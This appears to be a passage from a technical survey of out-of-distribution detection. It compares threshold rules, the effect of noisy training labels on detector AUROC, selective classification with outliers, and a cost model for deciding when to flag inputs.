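Fitting the threshold to correctly classified inliers also lowers the missed-outlier rate. The table shows the effect on the ResNet-50, averaged over eight outlier datasets. The last column gives the share of all inliers that the detector flags at the new threshold.

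| Score | Missed, accepting 95% of all inliers | Missed, accepting 95% of correctly classified inliers | All inliers flagged at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 66% | 49% | 13% |
| Maximum logit | 61% | 46% | 11% |
| Energy | 61% | 49% | 10% |
| ViM | 62% | 53% | 9% |
| GradNorm | 49% | 46% | 6% |

Softmax improves the most and matches energy. Averly and Chao consider the extra flags harmless because most of them, about 70% for softmax, fall on images that the classifier gets wrong. But the detector flags 13% of ordinary inputs instead of 5%, and someone has to deal with those flags whether or not they prevent an error.

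### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

The choice of rule matters more when the classifier makes more mistakes. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) studied this in *A noisy elephant in the room* by training classifiers on datasets with wrong labels. Some of the labels came from careless human annotators, and others were random replacements at the same rate, between 9% and 40%. They trained 396 classifiers across three architectures and tested 20 detectors on each. With wrong labels on only 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%.

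They also measured how well each detector separates outliers from correctly classified inliers and from misclassified ones. A random inlier is one that the classifier gets right with probability a, its accuracy, so the ordinary AUROC is a weighted average of the two results:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified).

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 95% when separating outliers from correctly classified inliers and 50% when separating them from misclassified inliers. Its overall AUROC is 92.8% if the classifier is 95% accurate, but 77% if the classifier is 60% accurate, even though the detector separates outliers from each group equally well in both cases.

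Softmax's median AUROC for separating misclassified inliers from outliers was about 50%, which is chance, and it was no higher for more accurate classifiers. Only GRAM, ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis score reached a median of 60%, and none of the other 16 detectors exceeded 55%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found that better classifiers make better detectors partly because those classifiers made fewer mistakes.

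Networks that started from ImageNet pretraining showed the same weakness when tested on unfamiliar bird species and aircraft models. Distance scores performed best with wrong labels in the small-image tests, probably because they depend less on the predicted class. They don't work well in every setting, since the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of only 64.8% for new classes in the ImageNet-OOD comparison.

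Whether a detector needs to distinguish misclassified inliers from outliers depends on its job. The distinction matters for a system that retrains on new classes, but not for one that sends every doubtful input to the same expert. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues want detectors to separate outliers from both correctly classified and misclassified inliers, but they end by asking whether detection should exclude misclassified inliers at all.

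### Selective classification with outliers

Selective classification is a separate line of research that aims to avoid wrong answers by letting a classifier decline to answer. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), such methods try to raise both coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. The original setting has no outliers. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) traces the extension to outliers to Xia and Bouganis (2022) and Narasimhan and others (2024), whose methods model inliers and outliers separately and then combine the results into one score. RLog, another method from 2024, uses the raw logits and also covers shifted inliers.

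The combined setting lets us judge a detector by its effect on the whole system. Suppose 10% of inputs come from SSB-hard and the rest are ImageNet photographs. Without a detector, the ResNet-50 classifies every input and is right 68% of the time. With a detector that uses the softmax score and a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified inliers, it classifies 85% of inputs and is right on 77% of those. If the outliers come from iNaturalist instead, it is right on 80% of the inputs it classifies.

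Few researchers evaluate detectors this way. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that even SIRC, a score designed to catch both mistakes and outliers, was evaluated on each separately. The paper calls joint evaluation more realistic but under-explored.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tests a classifier of toxic comments on a mixture of inliers and near outliers, and has it decline to answer the most suspect 20%. For one pair of datasets, the DICE score, which keeps only the strongest connections in the last layer, removed 34% of the outliers, compared with the 20% that declining at random would have removed. A language model trained with an extra class of synthetic outliers removed 60%, which left the classifier with a much lower error rate. Users care about this error rate, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to decide which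 flagged inliers are false alarms.

### Rates and costs for each group

The competing rules amount to different assumptions about cost. Let r be the cost of checking a flagged input, e the cost of acting on a wrong prediction for an inlier, and o the cost of acting on a prediction for an outlier. If an input has probability p of being an outlier and probability q of being a misclassified inlier, flagging it is worthwhile when

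p × o + q × e > r.

Setting e to zero gives the usual rule, under which only new classes matter, and setting it equal to o gives the model-specific rule, under which all wrong predictions are equally bad. A skin-lesion classifier may do less damage by confusing two harmless conditions than by labeling an unfamiliar cancer as harmless, so e could be well below o without being zero. In another application, e might be higher.

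In the ImageNet-R counts, which detector is cheaper depends on how much acting on a wrong prediction costs relative to checking a flagged image. Suppose a check costs 1 and acting on a wrong prediction costs k. For 1,000 images, softmax costs 471 + 218k and energy costs 805 + 27k. Softmax is cheaper if k is below about 1.7, and energy is cheaper above that, despite its false alarm rate of 81%. If k exceeds about seven, flagging every image is cheaper than using either detector at these thresholds. A fairer comparison would use the best threshold for each score at the given k.

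Settling the dispute for a particular use would take two kinds of measurement. Researchers would have to report, at one shared threshold, how often a detector flags outliers, and how often it flags correctly classified and misclassified inliers, with separate rates for ordinary and shifted inliers. Averly and Chao already report most of these rates. The operator would then have to measure the cost of a review and the harm from each kind of wrong prediction, using inputs in the proportions that the system receives. If the threshold that best limits review costs and harm stayed the same whether or not misclassified inliers counted as false alarms, the choice of rule would make no practical difference for that use. If the threshold changed, the operator could use these measurements to choose the rule.
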